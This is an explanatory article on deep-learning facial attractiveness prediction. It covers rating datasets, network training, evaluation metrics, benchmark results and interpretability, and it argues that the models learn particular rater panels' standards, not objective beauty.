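# Predicting facial attractiveness with deep networks, and whose standards of beauty the models learn

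## What does a facial beauty prediction model predict?

Researchers train facial beauty prediction models to predict the attractiveness rating that people would give a photograph of a face. The task belongs to computer vision, the part of computer science that deals with extracting information from images. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples.

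The examples come from people. A research group collects face photographs, asks a panel of raters to score each one, and averages the scores. The average, or panel mean, becomes the label of that face, meaning the answer the model should give when it receives the photograph as input. To build one widely used dataset, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *SCUT-FBP5500*, had 60 volunteers rate 5,500 faces from 1 to 5. If rater $j$ gives face $i$ the rating $r_{ij}$, and the panel has $m$ members, the label is

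$$y_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{ij}$$

and the model's output, $\hat{y}_i$, is an estimate of $y_i$. Scales differ between datasets. The two rated collections that *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025) describes run from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10, so a bare "4" means little.

Averaging also loses information. A face that half the panel rates 2 and the other half rates 4 gets the label 3, and so does a face that everybody rates 3. The panel mean is still the usual target, but some methods avoid this loss. *DisFace3DNet* (Rao, Luximon and Zhang, 2026) mentions models that predict the whole spread of ratings and others that learn which of two faces ranks higher.

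### How a network turns a face into a number

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. A convolutional neural network scans this grid with filters, which are much smaller grids of weights, five by five for example. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and moves to the next patch. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the weights typically start as random numbers, and training finds useful values for them.

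Each further layer applies filters to the feature maps of the layer before it. According to *Transfer Learning*, a university course page, early layers often respond to edges, colours and textures, and deeper layers combine these into more abstract features. An early network for this task, described in *SCUT-FBP* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2015), had six convolutional layers, with 50 feature maps in the first and 300 in the last. A pooling step followed each layer, shrinking each map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The network ended with a layer of 500 units, followed by a single unit whose value was the predicted rating.

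During training, the network computes a rating for a photograph, and the procedure takes the squared difference between that rating and the panel mean. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter this difference, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The procedure repeats these steps with more photographs and goes through the full set many times. Whatever the network learns about attractiveness during this training comes from the panel means, since no one specifies what makes a face attractive.

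A few thousand faces are not much for a network with millions of weights, so researchers rarely begin with random ones. They take a network that somebody has already trained on another task, often sorting everyday photographs into categories, and replace its last layer with a new one that outputs a rating. The part they keep is the backbone and the new part is the head. They can freeze the backbone and train only the head, or they can continue training the backbone too, which is fine-tuning. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) gives a current recipe. Its authors started from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and attached one head for 1-to-5 ratings and another for yes-or-no attractiveness labels on celebrity photographs. They trained for 20 passes through the data, with a step size a hundred times larger for the heads than for the backbone, so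 that the new parts could change quickly while the old part moved only a little. (DINOv3 is a transformer, a newer design that relates all patches of an image to one another. Fine-tuning works the same way.)

A large network can memorise its training faces, so researchers evaluate it on a separate test set. The standard procedure for the 5,500 faces is to divide them into five equal parts, train on four (4,400 images) and test on the fifth (1,100), then repeat until each part has been the test set once. Researchers also need a separate validation set for choices such as which version of the network to keep; Rao and colleagues take 440 of the 4,400 training images for this. Kalra and Peterson (2019), who used dating photographs in *Photofeeler-D3*, also made sure that nobody in their test set appeared in the training set, because a network could otherwise do well partly by recognising people.

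A facial beauty prediction model is usually tested on new faces rated by the same people who rated its training faces. In the 5,500-face dataset, the same 60 volunteers rated both the training and test faces. A good test result therefore means that the model can predict those volunteers' average opinion of new but similar photographs.

### Measuring the fit

Most studies report the Pearson correlation together with two measures of error. For $n$ test faces, with $\bar{y}$ the average label and $\bar{\hat{y}}$ the average prediction, the correlation is

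$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is large and positive when the faces that the panel rated above average also get above-average predictions. The bottom rescales the result so that it always lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that labels and predictions fall exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and wherever it starts. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE) measure how far the predictions miss, in rating points:

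$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i-y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2}$$

Because the RMSE squares each miss before averaging, a few large misses raise it more than many small ones. (Liang and colleagues expand MAE as "maximum absolute error". This must be a slip, since their MAE values are smaller than their RMSE values, and the largest error in a set can never be smaller than its RMSE.)

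The correlation and the errors can disagree completely. Take five invented faces and a model whose every prediction is one point too high:

| Face | Panel mean | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| E | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The panel means average 2.8 and the predictions average 3.8. In both columns, face A is 1.0 below the column's average, B is 0.4 below, and C, D and E are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 above. The products of these deviations add up to 1.00 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 2.06. Each sum of squares under the roots is also 2.06, so $r$ = 2.06/2.06 = 1, a perfect correlation. Yet every prediction is 1.0 too high, so the MAE and the RMSE are both 1.0, a quarter of the range from 1 to 5.

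A second model that outputs 2.8 for every photograph would have an MAE of 0.56 and an RMSE of about 0.64, both better than the first model's, even though it cannot tell faces apart. Strictly, its correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, but Kalra and Peterson count it as zero. They chose correlation as their metric because a model that always outputs the average of its training data would get a decent squared error. A constant offset does no harm when the scores are used to sort photographs, but it matters if someone takes the score itself as the panel's opinion.

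On the 5,500 faces, the best of the three networks that Liang and colleagues tested in 2018 reached a correlation of 0.900, an MAE of 0.229 and an RMSE of 0.302. The best results in the comparison that Rao and colleagues published in 2026 are a correlation of 0.939, an MAE of 0.180 and an RMSE of 0.238. The leading model's predictions therefore differ from the panel mean by about a fifth of a point on average. Correlation measures how closely the predictions and panel means follow a straight line, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that a model is right nine times out of ten.

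### From measured proportions to learned features

Computer scientists first approached the problem by measuring faces. A 2001 system by Aarabi and colleagues, cited in *Predicting Facial Beauty without Landmarks* (Gray, Yu and colleagues, 2010), used eight ratios between landmarks, which are points such as the corner of the mouth, and was tested on 80 images. In *Facial Attractiveness: Beauty and the Machine* (2006), Eisenthal, Dror and Ruppin used two sets of 92 photographs of women, one scored by 28 raters and the other by 18, on a seven-step scale. They combined facial distances and ratios with indicators of symmetry, skin smoothness and hair colour. They also tried eigenfaces, a method that describes each photograph as a mixture of standard face-like images and needs no landmarks. *A Humanlike Predictor of Facial Attractiveness*, by Kagian, Dror and colleagues, used a larger set of geometry,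 colour and texture features, again to predict average human scores.

All these systems needed someone to decide beforehand which properties of a face might matter, and usually someone to mark the landmarks by hand. Gray and colleagues dropped both requirements. They gathered 2,056 photographs of women, mostly low-quality phone pictures from a photo-rating website, and had 30 raters repeatedly choose the more attractive of two faces. From roughly 10,000 choices, they computed scores for the faces that contradicted as few of the choices as possible. They then trained several small convolutional networks on half of the photographs and tested them on the rest. The best network had only 2,974 adjustable numbers and reached a correlation of 0.458 with these scores, against 0.180 for eigenfaces.

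Convolutional networks became the dominant method in the field from 2015, which Kalra and Peterson attribute to the availability of pretrained networks and easier access to public data. Xie and colleagues tested one on photographs of 500 Asian women, using five random splits into 400 training and 100 test faces. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.819 with human ratings, compared with 0.648 for their best combination of hand-designed features. Three years later, Liang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their best network reached 0.900, while the best method based on 18 facial ratios reached 0.674.

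Gray and colleagues accepted any lighting, pose and expression, whereas Xie and colleagues used frontal portraits with neutral faces and plain backgrounds. The rise from 0.458 to 0.819 over five years should therefore not be read as progress in method. The eigenface method achieved 0.40 on 92 studio photographs in the 2006 work but less than half that on the phone pictures, which shows how much the choice of photographs matters. Comparisons on the same set of faces, such as 0.458 against 0.180, are better evidence that learned features beat the older ones.

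### Three readings of a score

If a network outputs 3.6 for a photograph, the score could be read as an estimate of the average rating it would get from the people who rated the training photographs, or from people in general. It could also be read as a measure of how attractive the face is, regardless of who rates it.

A facial beauty prediction model is trained only to predict a panel's ratings. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to a set of ratings, so training that minimises squared differences pushes the model's output towards the panel's mean rating. If a panel with different tastes rated the same photographs, the same network and training procedure would produce different scores, and neither set would be wrong. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their scores describe mean ratings "within the population and rating context represented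 by SCUT-FBP5500". Each score also applies to a particular photograph rather than to the person in it. Kalra and Peterson print four pictures of one person that received very different scores.

Claiming that a model predicts what people in general would think requires either raters who represent people in general or evidence that it hardly matters who the raters are. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's scores with ratings from a new group. The researchers trained a network on the 5,500 faces, whose raters were in China, and it reached a correlation of 0.92 on faces held back from training. Then 550 adults in the United States rated 1,374 other images, a mix of photographs and AI-generated faces. The network's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with these ratings, just short of the researchers' preset threshold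 of 0.50. The American raters used a scale from 1 to 7, but that cannot explain the drop, because correlation does not depend on scale. Differences in national taste may not explain the whole drop either, because the images also changed, and a network trained only on photographs may do badly on synthetic faces. Even so, the result rules out quoting 0.92 as the model's accuracy for people in general.

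The same researchers trained a second network of identical design on another dataset, with different faces rated by a different panel. They then compared the two networks' scores for AI-generated faces. The first network scored faces from prompts for men slightly higher than those from prompts for women. The second gave higher scores to the faces from prompts for women, by almost one standard deviation, a disagreement that using only one network would not have revealed.

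The training data contain no measure of what a face is worth, though the field's vocabulary can suggest otherwise. Liang and colleagues call the average of their 60 raters' scores the "ground-truth". In machine learning this means the label against which a model is graded, but to an outsider it sounds like a fact about the person in the picture. Kalra and Peterson describe the goal of facial beauty prediction as predicting "objective attractiveness", but a few pages later they say, accurately, that their labels are noisy estimates of what a population would answer on average, not the "true score" of an image. Alvero and colleagues likewise treat ratings by both people and models as measures of particular standards.

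If raters everywhere agreed, the score would measure a face's tendency to please people in general. That tendency is in a sense a property of the face itself, but it is still a fact about how people respond. Whether the response makes one face better than another, or entitles its owner to anything, is a question of value that more ratings would not answer.

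## How is a network trained to predict attractiveness ratings?

Training a network on rated photographs involves many small decisions, including how to crop the faces, how to scale the ratings, which weights to adjust and when to stop. Chandon Hamel and Mike Busch describe theirs in detail in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*. They built their models to compare scores between ethnic groups, but their training method is an ordinary one.

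### From photograph to score

Hamel and Busch first cropped each photograph to the face using MTCNN, a face detector made of a chain of small convolutional networks that draws a box around the face. MTCNN found no face in 2,015 of the 86,744 images in FairFace, a separate collection of unrated photographs, so Hamel and Busch left those images out. The box is rarely square, but the network that predicts ratings requires square input. Stretching the crop would change the proportions of the face, so they filled the missing strips with black. A tight crop removes hair and surroundings that the raters saw. Alvero and colleagues kept a margin of 20 pixels around the detected face.

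The next step was to rescale the labels. Hamel and Busch trained one model on SCUT-FBP5500, the dataset of 5,500 faces, and another on MEBeauty, a set of 2,550 faces. They mapped both rating scales onto the range from 0 to 1. For the 1-to-5 scale this means

$$y_i' = \frac{y_i-1}{4}$$

so a panel mean of 3 becomes 0.5, and an error of 0.1 corresponds to 0.4 rating points. The pixel values needed rescaling too. The backbone had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. For each colour channel, Hamel and Busch subtracted ImageNet's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that the pretrained weights received numbers in the range they were fitted to.

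During training, the program randomly altered the photographs but kept their labels. It could mirror a face, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, or crop the picture to 80 to 100% of the original and enlarge the result. This technique, called augmentation, makes it harder for a network to memorise particular images, but it assumes that the panel would have given the altered photograph the same mean rating. That is plausible for a slight tilt. It is a riskier assumption when the skin is altered, as Rao and colleagues did by varying its brightness and contrast by up to 15%, given how much skin matters in their own results.

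Hamel and Busch used two thirds of the faces for training, two ninths for validation and one ninth for testing, or roughly 3,670, 1,220 and 610 of the 5,500. Their backbone was ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers. Networks this deep are hard to train if every layer has to transform its input from scratch. A residual network therefore groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input $x$ to its output, giving $x + F(x)$, so that a block only has to learn a correction. Hamel and Busch replaced the last layer of ResNet-152 with one that has a single output:

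$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of 2,048 features that the backbone computes for a photograph, and $w$ and $b$ together hold 2,049 new adjustable numbers. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, was the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE.

Hamel and Busch trained their network in three phases. They first froze the backbone and trained only the new layer. That layer's weights start out random, and correcting its large early errors could damage useful features in an unfrozen backbone. They then unfroze the last group of convolutional layers, and finally the group before it. The earliest layers kept their ImageNet weights throughout. In the first phase, the step size started at 0.003 and halved whenever the validation error had stopped improving for two passes through the data. Training stopped after five passes without improvement. Each new phase began from the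 best version so far. Stopping early matters with so few faces. The DINOv3 model in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, for example, reached its best validation result after the second of its 20 passes.

The finished model had a mean squared error of 0.008 on the test faces. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) was therefore 0.089, or about 0.36 points on the original rating scale. Hamel and Busch call this comparable to the RMSE of 0.302 that Liang and colleagues obtained with ResNeXt-50, a related 50-layer network. Hamel and Busch's error is almost a fifth larger, but they trained on 67% of the faces, while Liang and colleagues trained on 80%. When Liang and colleagues trained on only 60%, the RMSE was 0.333 for ResNeXt-50 and 0.370 for the 18-layer ResNet-18. The error of Hamel and Busch's 152-layer network falls between these two, so its extra depth helped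 little, if at all.

### Predicting the whole spread of ratings

A squared-error loss uses nothing but the panel mean. Fan and colleagues proposed a richer target in *Label distribution based facial attractiveness computation by deep residual learning* (2016): the share of raters who chose each score. The last layer then needs one output $z_k$ for every possible score $s_k$. A function called softmax turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss compares them with the panel's actual shares $p_k$. Fan and colleagues tried two measures of the difference, ordinary distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the latter, the calculation is

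$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}} \qquad\qquad L = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{\hat{p}_k} \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \sum_k s_k\,\hat{p}_k$$

The last formula turns the predicted distribution back into a single score by taking its average.

For the face that half the panel rates 2 and half rates 4, one network might give the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05, while another gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. Both predict the panel's average of 3, so both have a squared error of zero. The Kullback–Leibler loss is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 for the network that predicts the split and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the one that predicts agreement on 3.

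Later methods often combine such losses. *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (2020) trains a network to predict both the distribution of ratings and its average. *ComboLoss for Facial Attractiveness Analysis with Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2020) treats the rating as a category, as an average over categories and as a plain number, and adds the three losses.

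Some newer versions lose part of the method's advantage. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Ranking Information Based Network for Facial Beauty Prediction*, replace the actual ratings of each face with a normal curve that has the same mean and spread, divided into 80 intervals. Rao and colleagues do much the same with 21 intervals. A normal curve has a single peak, and for the divided panel above, that peak is at 3, a score nobody gave. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Attractiveness Prediction in Live Streaming*, add a loss term that penalises predictions with more than one peak because, they argue, people's perception of attractiveness rarely has several peaks. That may be true for most faces, but these models cannot represent the faces that divide a panel.

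Learning the distribution of ratings does not necessarily improve the predicted mean. When Rao and colleagues removed the distribution losses from their model, its correlation with the panel means fell only from 0.890 to 0.889, but the divergence between predicted and target distributions rose from 0.10 to 0.51. The method is therefore worth using to predict how much raters disagree about a face, which the usual benchmark does not measure.

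### Learning from comparisons

Labels also contain an order: a face with a panel mean of 4.0 should score higher than one with 3.0. Lyu and colleagues add a loss for this. For two photographs $u$ and $v$ with predicted scores $E_u$ and $E_v$, they compute

$$S_{u,v} = \frac{e^{E_u-E_v}}{1+e^{E_u-E_v}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the model's confidence that $u$ ranks above $v$. If $u$ does have the higher label, the loss is $-\ln S_{u,v}$. Suppose the labels are 4.0 and 3.0 but the network predicts 3.1 and 3.4. Then $S$ is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. Correct predictions of 4.0 and 3.0 give an $S$ of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31.

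The ranking loss is still above zero when both predictions are exactly right, so training on it alone would keep pushing the scores apart. It also depends only on the difference between predictions, so adding a point to every prediction would not change it. For both reasons, researchers combine it with an ordinary regression loss. Lin, Liang and Jin's 2019 method, *R3CNN*, uses one network for ranking and another for regression. Lyu and colleagues use a single backbone for both, which shortens training.

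Li and colleagues obtain the probability from a model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the appeal of a face varies from one judgement to the next around a fixed value. If the appeal of each face has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two faces has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the probability that face $i$ is judged more attractive than face $j$ is $\Psi\big((\hat{Q}_i-\hat{Q}_j)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the predicted score and $\Psi$ the cumulative normal curve. In an ablation study, they removed parts of the model one at a time and tested one module on LiveBeauty, their own dataset of 10,000 faces from a live-streaming platform. The ranking losses raised the module's Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the faces, from 0.919 to 0.920, but lowered its Pearson correlation from 0.891 to 0.863. Rao and colleagues found practically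 no effect on either measure when they dropped their own ranking losses.

### Attention and hybrid networks

Other researchers change the network more than the loss. One such change is an attention module, which gives some features more weight than others, depending on the photograph. In the squeeze-and-excitation design, the module averages each feature map to one number, passes these numbers through a small network that outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each map, and multiplies each map by its weight. Other modules weight regions of the image. According to the survey in *Uncertainty-oriented Order Learning for Facial Beauty Prediction* (2024), one method marks which pixels belong to each part of the face and learns how important each part is, while another adjusts the network's filters to attributes of the face.

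Transformers consist largely of attention. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one patch with the keys of all the patches to measure how relevant each of them is, turns the results into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all patches at once,

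$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. A convolutional filter covers only a small area, so relations between distant parts of the face emerge only after many layers. Attention can relate the eyes to the jaw in a single layer, but transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels and usually need more training data.

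Hybrid models combine two kinds of network to get the benefits of both. In *Scale-Interaction Transformer* (Boukhari, 2025), a small convolutional backbone produces a 7-by-7 grid of features. Filters of three sizes process this grid in parallel, and the average and maximum of the outputs for each size form a list of 128 numbers. A transformer relates the three lists to one another before a last layer computes the score. On the same test faces, the backbone alone reached a correlation of 0.900, the backbone with the three filter sizes 0.908, and the full model 0.919. *FairViT-GAN* (Boukhari, 2025) runs a convolutional network and a transformer side by side and joins their features, with an extra training step meant to remove information about ethnicity. *VM-BeautyNet* (2025) pairs a transformer with Mamba, a design that processes the patches in sequence while keeping a running summary, which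 takes less computation than comparing every pair.

FPEM, the model Li and colleagues propose, also uses language. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how well a photograph fits five descriptions ranging from "bad" to "perfect" attractiveness. It converts the five similarities to probabilities, then averages the five levels, weighted by those probabilities, to get a score. Without further training, CLIP's scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with the panel means on LiveBeauty, so Li and colleagues trained its image half on rated faces, then combined it with a transformer and features from a face-recognition network.

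### Accuracy on SCUT-FBP5500

The table lists results on SCUT-FBP5500. Five-fold figures are averages over five trained models, while 60/40 figures come from one model trained on 3,300 faces and tested on 2,200.

| Method | Year of result | Correlation | MAE | How tested | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 facial ratios | 2018 | 0.674 | 0.391 | Average of ten folds | Liang and colleagues |
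| AlexNet | 2018 | 0.863 | 0.265 | Average of five folds | Liang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | 2018 | 0.890 | 0.242 | Average of five folds | Liang and colleagues |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2018 | 0.900 | 0.229 | Average of five folds | Liang and colleagues |
| ResNeXt-50 | 2018 | 0.878 | 0.252 | One 60/40 split | Liang and colleagues |
| ResNeXt-50, retrained | 2025 | 0.911 | – | One 60/40 split | Li and colleagues |
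| R3CNN | 2019 | 0.914 | 0.212 | Not stated with the figure | Rao and colleagues |
| NAS4FBP | 2022 | 0.939 | 0.180 | Not stated with the figure | Rao and colleagues |
| Ranking network of Lyu and colleagues | 2024 | 0.928 | 0.191 | Not stated with the figure | Rao and colleagues |
| Scale-Interaction Transformer | 2025 | 0.919 | 0.218 | One fold of five | Boukhari |
| VM-BeautyNet | 2025 | 0.921 | 0.209 | Not stated with the figure | *VM-BeautyNet* |
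| FairViT-GAN | 2025 | 0.923 | 0.209 | One fold of five | Boukhari |
| FPEM | 2025 | 0.939 | – | One 60/40 split | Li and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 2026 | 0.920 | – | One held-out set | Alvero and colleagues |
| DisFace3DNet | 2026 | 0.890 | 0.258 | Average of five folds | Rao and colleagues |

Neural networks clearly predict ratings much better than facial ratios do. Most later improvements are around 0.01 or less, and at that size the choice of test faces matters as much as the method. In Liang and colleagues' fold-by-fold results, ResNet-18 scored between 0.879 and 0.900, though only the split of faces into training and test sets changed. Its best score was higher than ResNeXt-50's on three of the five folds, so a researcher who tested each network on a different single fold could have ranked them the wrong way round.

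A difference of 0.01 can still be real. ResNeXt-50 did better than ResNet-18 on the same faces in all five folds, by 0.006 to 0.014, which is much stronger evidence than one pair of numbers from different papers. For a single fold of 1,100 faces and a correlation near 0.92, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.005, which is how much the correlation typically varies by chance depending on which faces are drawn. The Scale-Interaction Transformer leads R3CNN by 0.0045, or about one standard error. Boukhari calls the model a new state of the art but also lists the use of a single fold as a limitation.

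The amount of training data also affects the results. With the same network, Liang and colleagues' score fell by about 0.02 when they trained on 60% of the faces instead of 80%. Comparison tables often mix results from these two splits. Rao and colleagues, for example, took the ResNeXt-50 figure in their table from the 60/40 experiment by Li and colleagues, who had retrained the network themselves. Li and colleagues' score of 0.911 is 0.033 higher than the 2018 result for the same network and the same proportion of training faces. Training an old network better therefore produced a larger gain than those reported for most new designs, and brought its score nearly level with that of R3CNN, whose backbone is also ResNeXt-50.

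The 2025 hybrids' claims to a record do not hold up either. *Scale-Interaction Transformer*, *FairViT-GAN* and *VM-BeautyNet* each claim a new best result after a comparison in which R3CNN is a leading rival. But the table by Rao and colleagues lists a correlation of 0.937 from 2020 and one of 0.939 from 2022. The 2022 result came from NAS4FBP, which found its network design by automatic search.

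*FairViT-GAN* has a more serious problem. Its ablation study gives the correlation, MAE and RMSE of three reduced versions of the model, and all nine numbers match, to four decimal places, those in its comparison table for ResNeXt-50, an attention network called DyAttenConv, and R3CNN. The full model's overall MAE is also inconsistent with its MAEs for the two groups in the test set. These are 0.211 for Asian faces and 0.217 for Caucasian faces, so the overall MAE should lie between them, but it is given as 0.2094. Until someone explains these figures, they are not evidence that combining the two kinds of network helps.

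The 2026 results do not beat the record. Alvero and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 as a measuring tool, and it performs as well as the elaborate hybrids. Rao and colleagues accepted a lower correlation to get a model whose scores can be broken down. The best result in their comparison of about two dozen models is four years old.

Small gains on this benchmark are also weak evidence of better performance on other photographs. *Uncertainty-oriented Order Learning for Facial Beauty Prediction* argues that methods which map each face directly to a score may generalise weakly, and an experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They trained 13 models on LiveBeauty and tested them on all of SCUT-FBP5500. FPEM's correlation was 0.892 on new LiveBeauty faces and 0.579 on SCUT-FBP5500. ResNeXt-50 fell from 0.879 to 0.467. A plain vision transformer did worse than ResNeXt-50 on LiveBeauty but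 better on SCUT-FBP5500, at 0.548. The drop is more than ten times the differences between most of the models in the table, but it cannot be attributed to any single cause because the photographs, the people shown and the raters all differ between the two datasets.

### What trained networks respond to

Researchers need separate experiments to find out which properties of a face a network has learned to use. One way is to withhold information. In *A New Humanlike Facial Attractiveness Predictor with Cascaded Fine-Tuning Deep Learning Model*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) separated lightness from colour in 500 portraits of Asian women. They used a smoothing filter to reduce the lightness channel to broad areas of light and shade, which they call the base layer. The detail layer contains what the filter removed, mostly fine texture and edges, and they take it to represent the smoothness of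 the face.

Xu and colleagues then trained a network on one input at a time. The correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for the detail layer, 0.83 for the ordinary colour photograph and 0.79 for the base layer. The two colour channels without lightness gave 0.76 and 0.61. Training on the detail layer, then fine-tuning on the base layer and the colour photograph in turn, raised the correlation to 0.88. Feeding in all three together gave only 0.62, which they could not explain.

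With 100 test faces, the standard error of these correlations is about 0.03, so the detail layer's lead over the colour photograph means little. Surprisingly, a network given no colour did about as well as one given the full photograph. The detail layer includes the outlines of eyes, brows and lips as well as skin, so its result can't be attributed to skin alone. The experiment measures how well the ratings can be predicted from each layer, but a network given the full photograph may rely on something else.

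Xu and colleagues also displayed the feature maps inside their network for four faces. The background faded, while the contours of the face, and especially the eyes and mouth, stood out. The first two layers also kept some information about the skin.

Later studies use heat maps, which colour the regions of a photograph by their influence on the score. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It calculates how much the score would change if the values in a map rose slightly, averages this over the map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and adds up the weighted maps:

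$$\text{heat map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heat map is coarse because the last layer of a residual network has only 7 by 7 cells for a typical input of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell of the map therefore corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide.

Boukhari applied Grad-CAM to the convolutional half of *FairViT-GAN* and a comparable method to its transformer half. On highly rated faces, the convolutional half responded mainly to the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the lips, while the transformer half responded to broader areas such as the jawline and cheeks. On low-rated faces, the maps often highlighted blemishes and shadows. Boukhari concludes that the model does not depend on spurious correlations. The published figure shows four faces, and more maps would not establish that conclusion either, because a map shows only that a region affected the score.

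If one panel likes thick eyebrows and another likes thin ones, networks trained on their ratings might give scores of $3 + 0.5t$ and $3 - 0.5t$, where $t$ is the thickness of the brows compared with the average. The eyebrows affect both scores equally strongly, so a map of the strength of that influence would look the same for both networks. Grad-CAM keeps only regions that raise the score, so it would highlight thick brows with the first network and thin brows with the second. Neither map would show that thickness was the reason, since colour or shape could produce the same bright patch. The standard a network has learned is the way its score changes as a feature changes, which a heat map of a single photograph doesn't show.

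Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Beauty via Deep Facial Features*, used a generative network to change one attribute at a time in pictures of 50 celebrities. They showed people the original beside the edited version and collected 10,000 choices. Adding heavy makeup was the most popular change, while a bigger nose and an older face were the least popular. These are the participants' preferences, but a researcher could run the same pairs through a facial beauty prediction model to see whether the score rises or falls.

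DisFace3DNet, by Rao and colleagues, takes another route: it builds the explanation into the model. Software first reconstructs a three-dimensional head from the photograph and separates facial shape, skin, lighting, expression and pose. Hair and background come from an image segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a region. Separate branches of the network turn the seven components into seven scores, and the predicted rating is a weighted sum of these. If $C_{i,k}$ is the amount that component $k$ contributes to the rating of face $i$, its share of the variation is

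$$p_k = 100\,\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j} \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|C_{i,k}-\bar{C}_k\big|$$

where $N$ is the number of faces and $\bar{C}_k$ the component's average contribution. A component that adds the same amount to every face thus has a share of zero. Skin accounted for 34% of the variation, hair for 21% and facial shape for 18%. Background came next with 11%, followed by expression (8%), lighting (7%) and pose (1%).

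Skin had the most influence, which fits how Xu and colleagues had interpreted their detail layer eleven years earlier. However, both datasets come from the same university and may share its habits of choosing photographs and raters. The background's share dropped to between 1 and 6% within each of the dataset's four groups (Asian and Caucasian men and women), so much of its influence came from differences between the groups' pictures. This is a reason for caution, because a network that receives the whole image can pick up those differences.

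To check what the scores mean, Rao and colleagues asked 20 people to compare pairs of faces on one component at a time. Excluding "unsure" answers, their choices matched the model's order in 73% of comparisons for both facial shape and skin, and 65% for hair. When the component score and the overall rating ranked the two faces in opposite order, 61% of choices followed the component score, which suggests that people were not simply choosing the face they found more attractive overall. For expression, agreement was 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. The study did not test lighting, background or pose.

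Rao and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a multimodal language model, estimate how much each component raised or lowered the rating of each of the 5,500 photographs, and they trained the branches partly on these estimates. When they left the estimates out, the correlation with the panel means stayed almost the same, at 0.890, but the component scores changed considerably. The score for expression went from a weak positive correlation with GPT-5.5's estimates to a negative one. Different ways of dividing a rating among the components can therefore fit the panel means about equally well, so the 34% for skin describes this model and cannot be read as the weight that the 60 raters gave to skin.

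## Whose ratings do the models learn from?

The 60 raters behind SCUT-FBP5500 supplied the labels for many of the published results in facial beauty prediction. Other datasets have panels of five to several hundred people. *KurdFace-1000* (Ibrahem and Abdulazeez, 2026) describes a set of Kurdish faces rated by a very small panel. MEBeauty has the largest panel in the table below. *Personalized facial beauty assessment* (Lebedeva, Ying and Guo, 2022) analysed MEBeauty's ratings, and in 2026 Irina Lebedeva published a revised version of the data under the title *MEBeauty*.

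Most of the details in the table come from the people who built the datasets. Liu and colleagues describe the US ratings, and Lebedeva and colleagues report the ethnicity of the Hot-or-Not and SCUT-FBP raters.

| Dataset | Faces | Raters | Ratings per face | Known about the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-or-Not | 2,056 women | 30 | About 10 comparisons | Caucasian |
| SCUT-FBP | 500 Asian women | 75 | About 70 | Asian |
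| SCUT-FBP5500 | 5,500 Asian and Caucasian people | 60 | 60 | Asian, aged 18 to 27 |
| 10k US Adult Faces | 2,222 with ratings | – | 12 | Mechanical Turk respondents |
| MEBeauty | About 2,500 people from six ethnic groups | 593 | About 28 | Gender, ethnicity and age band for a minority |
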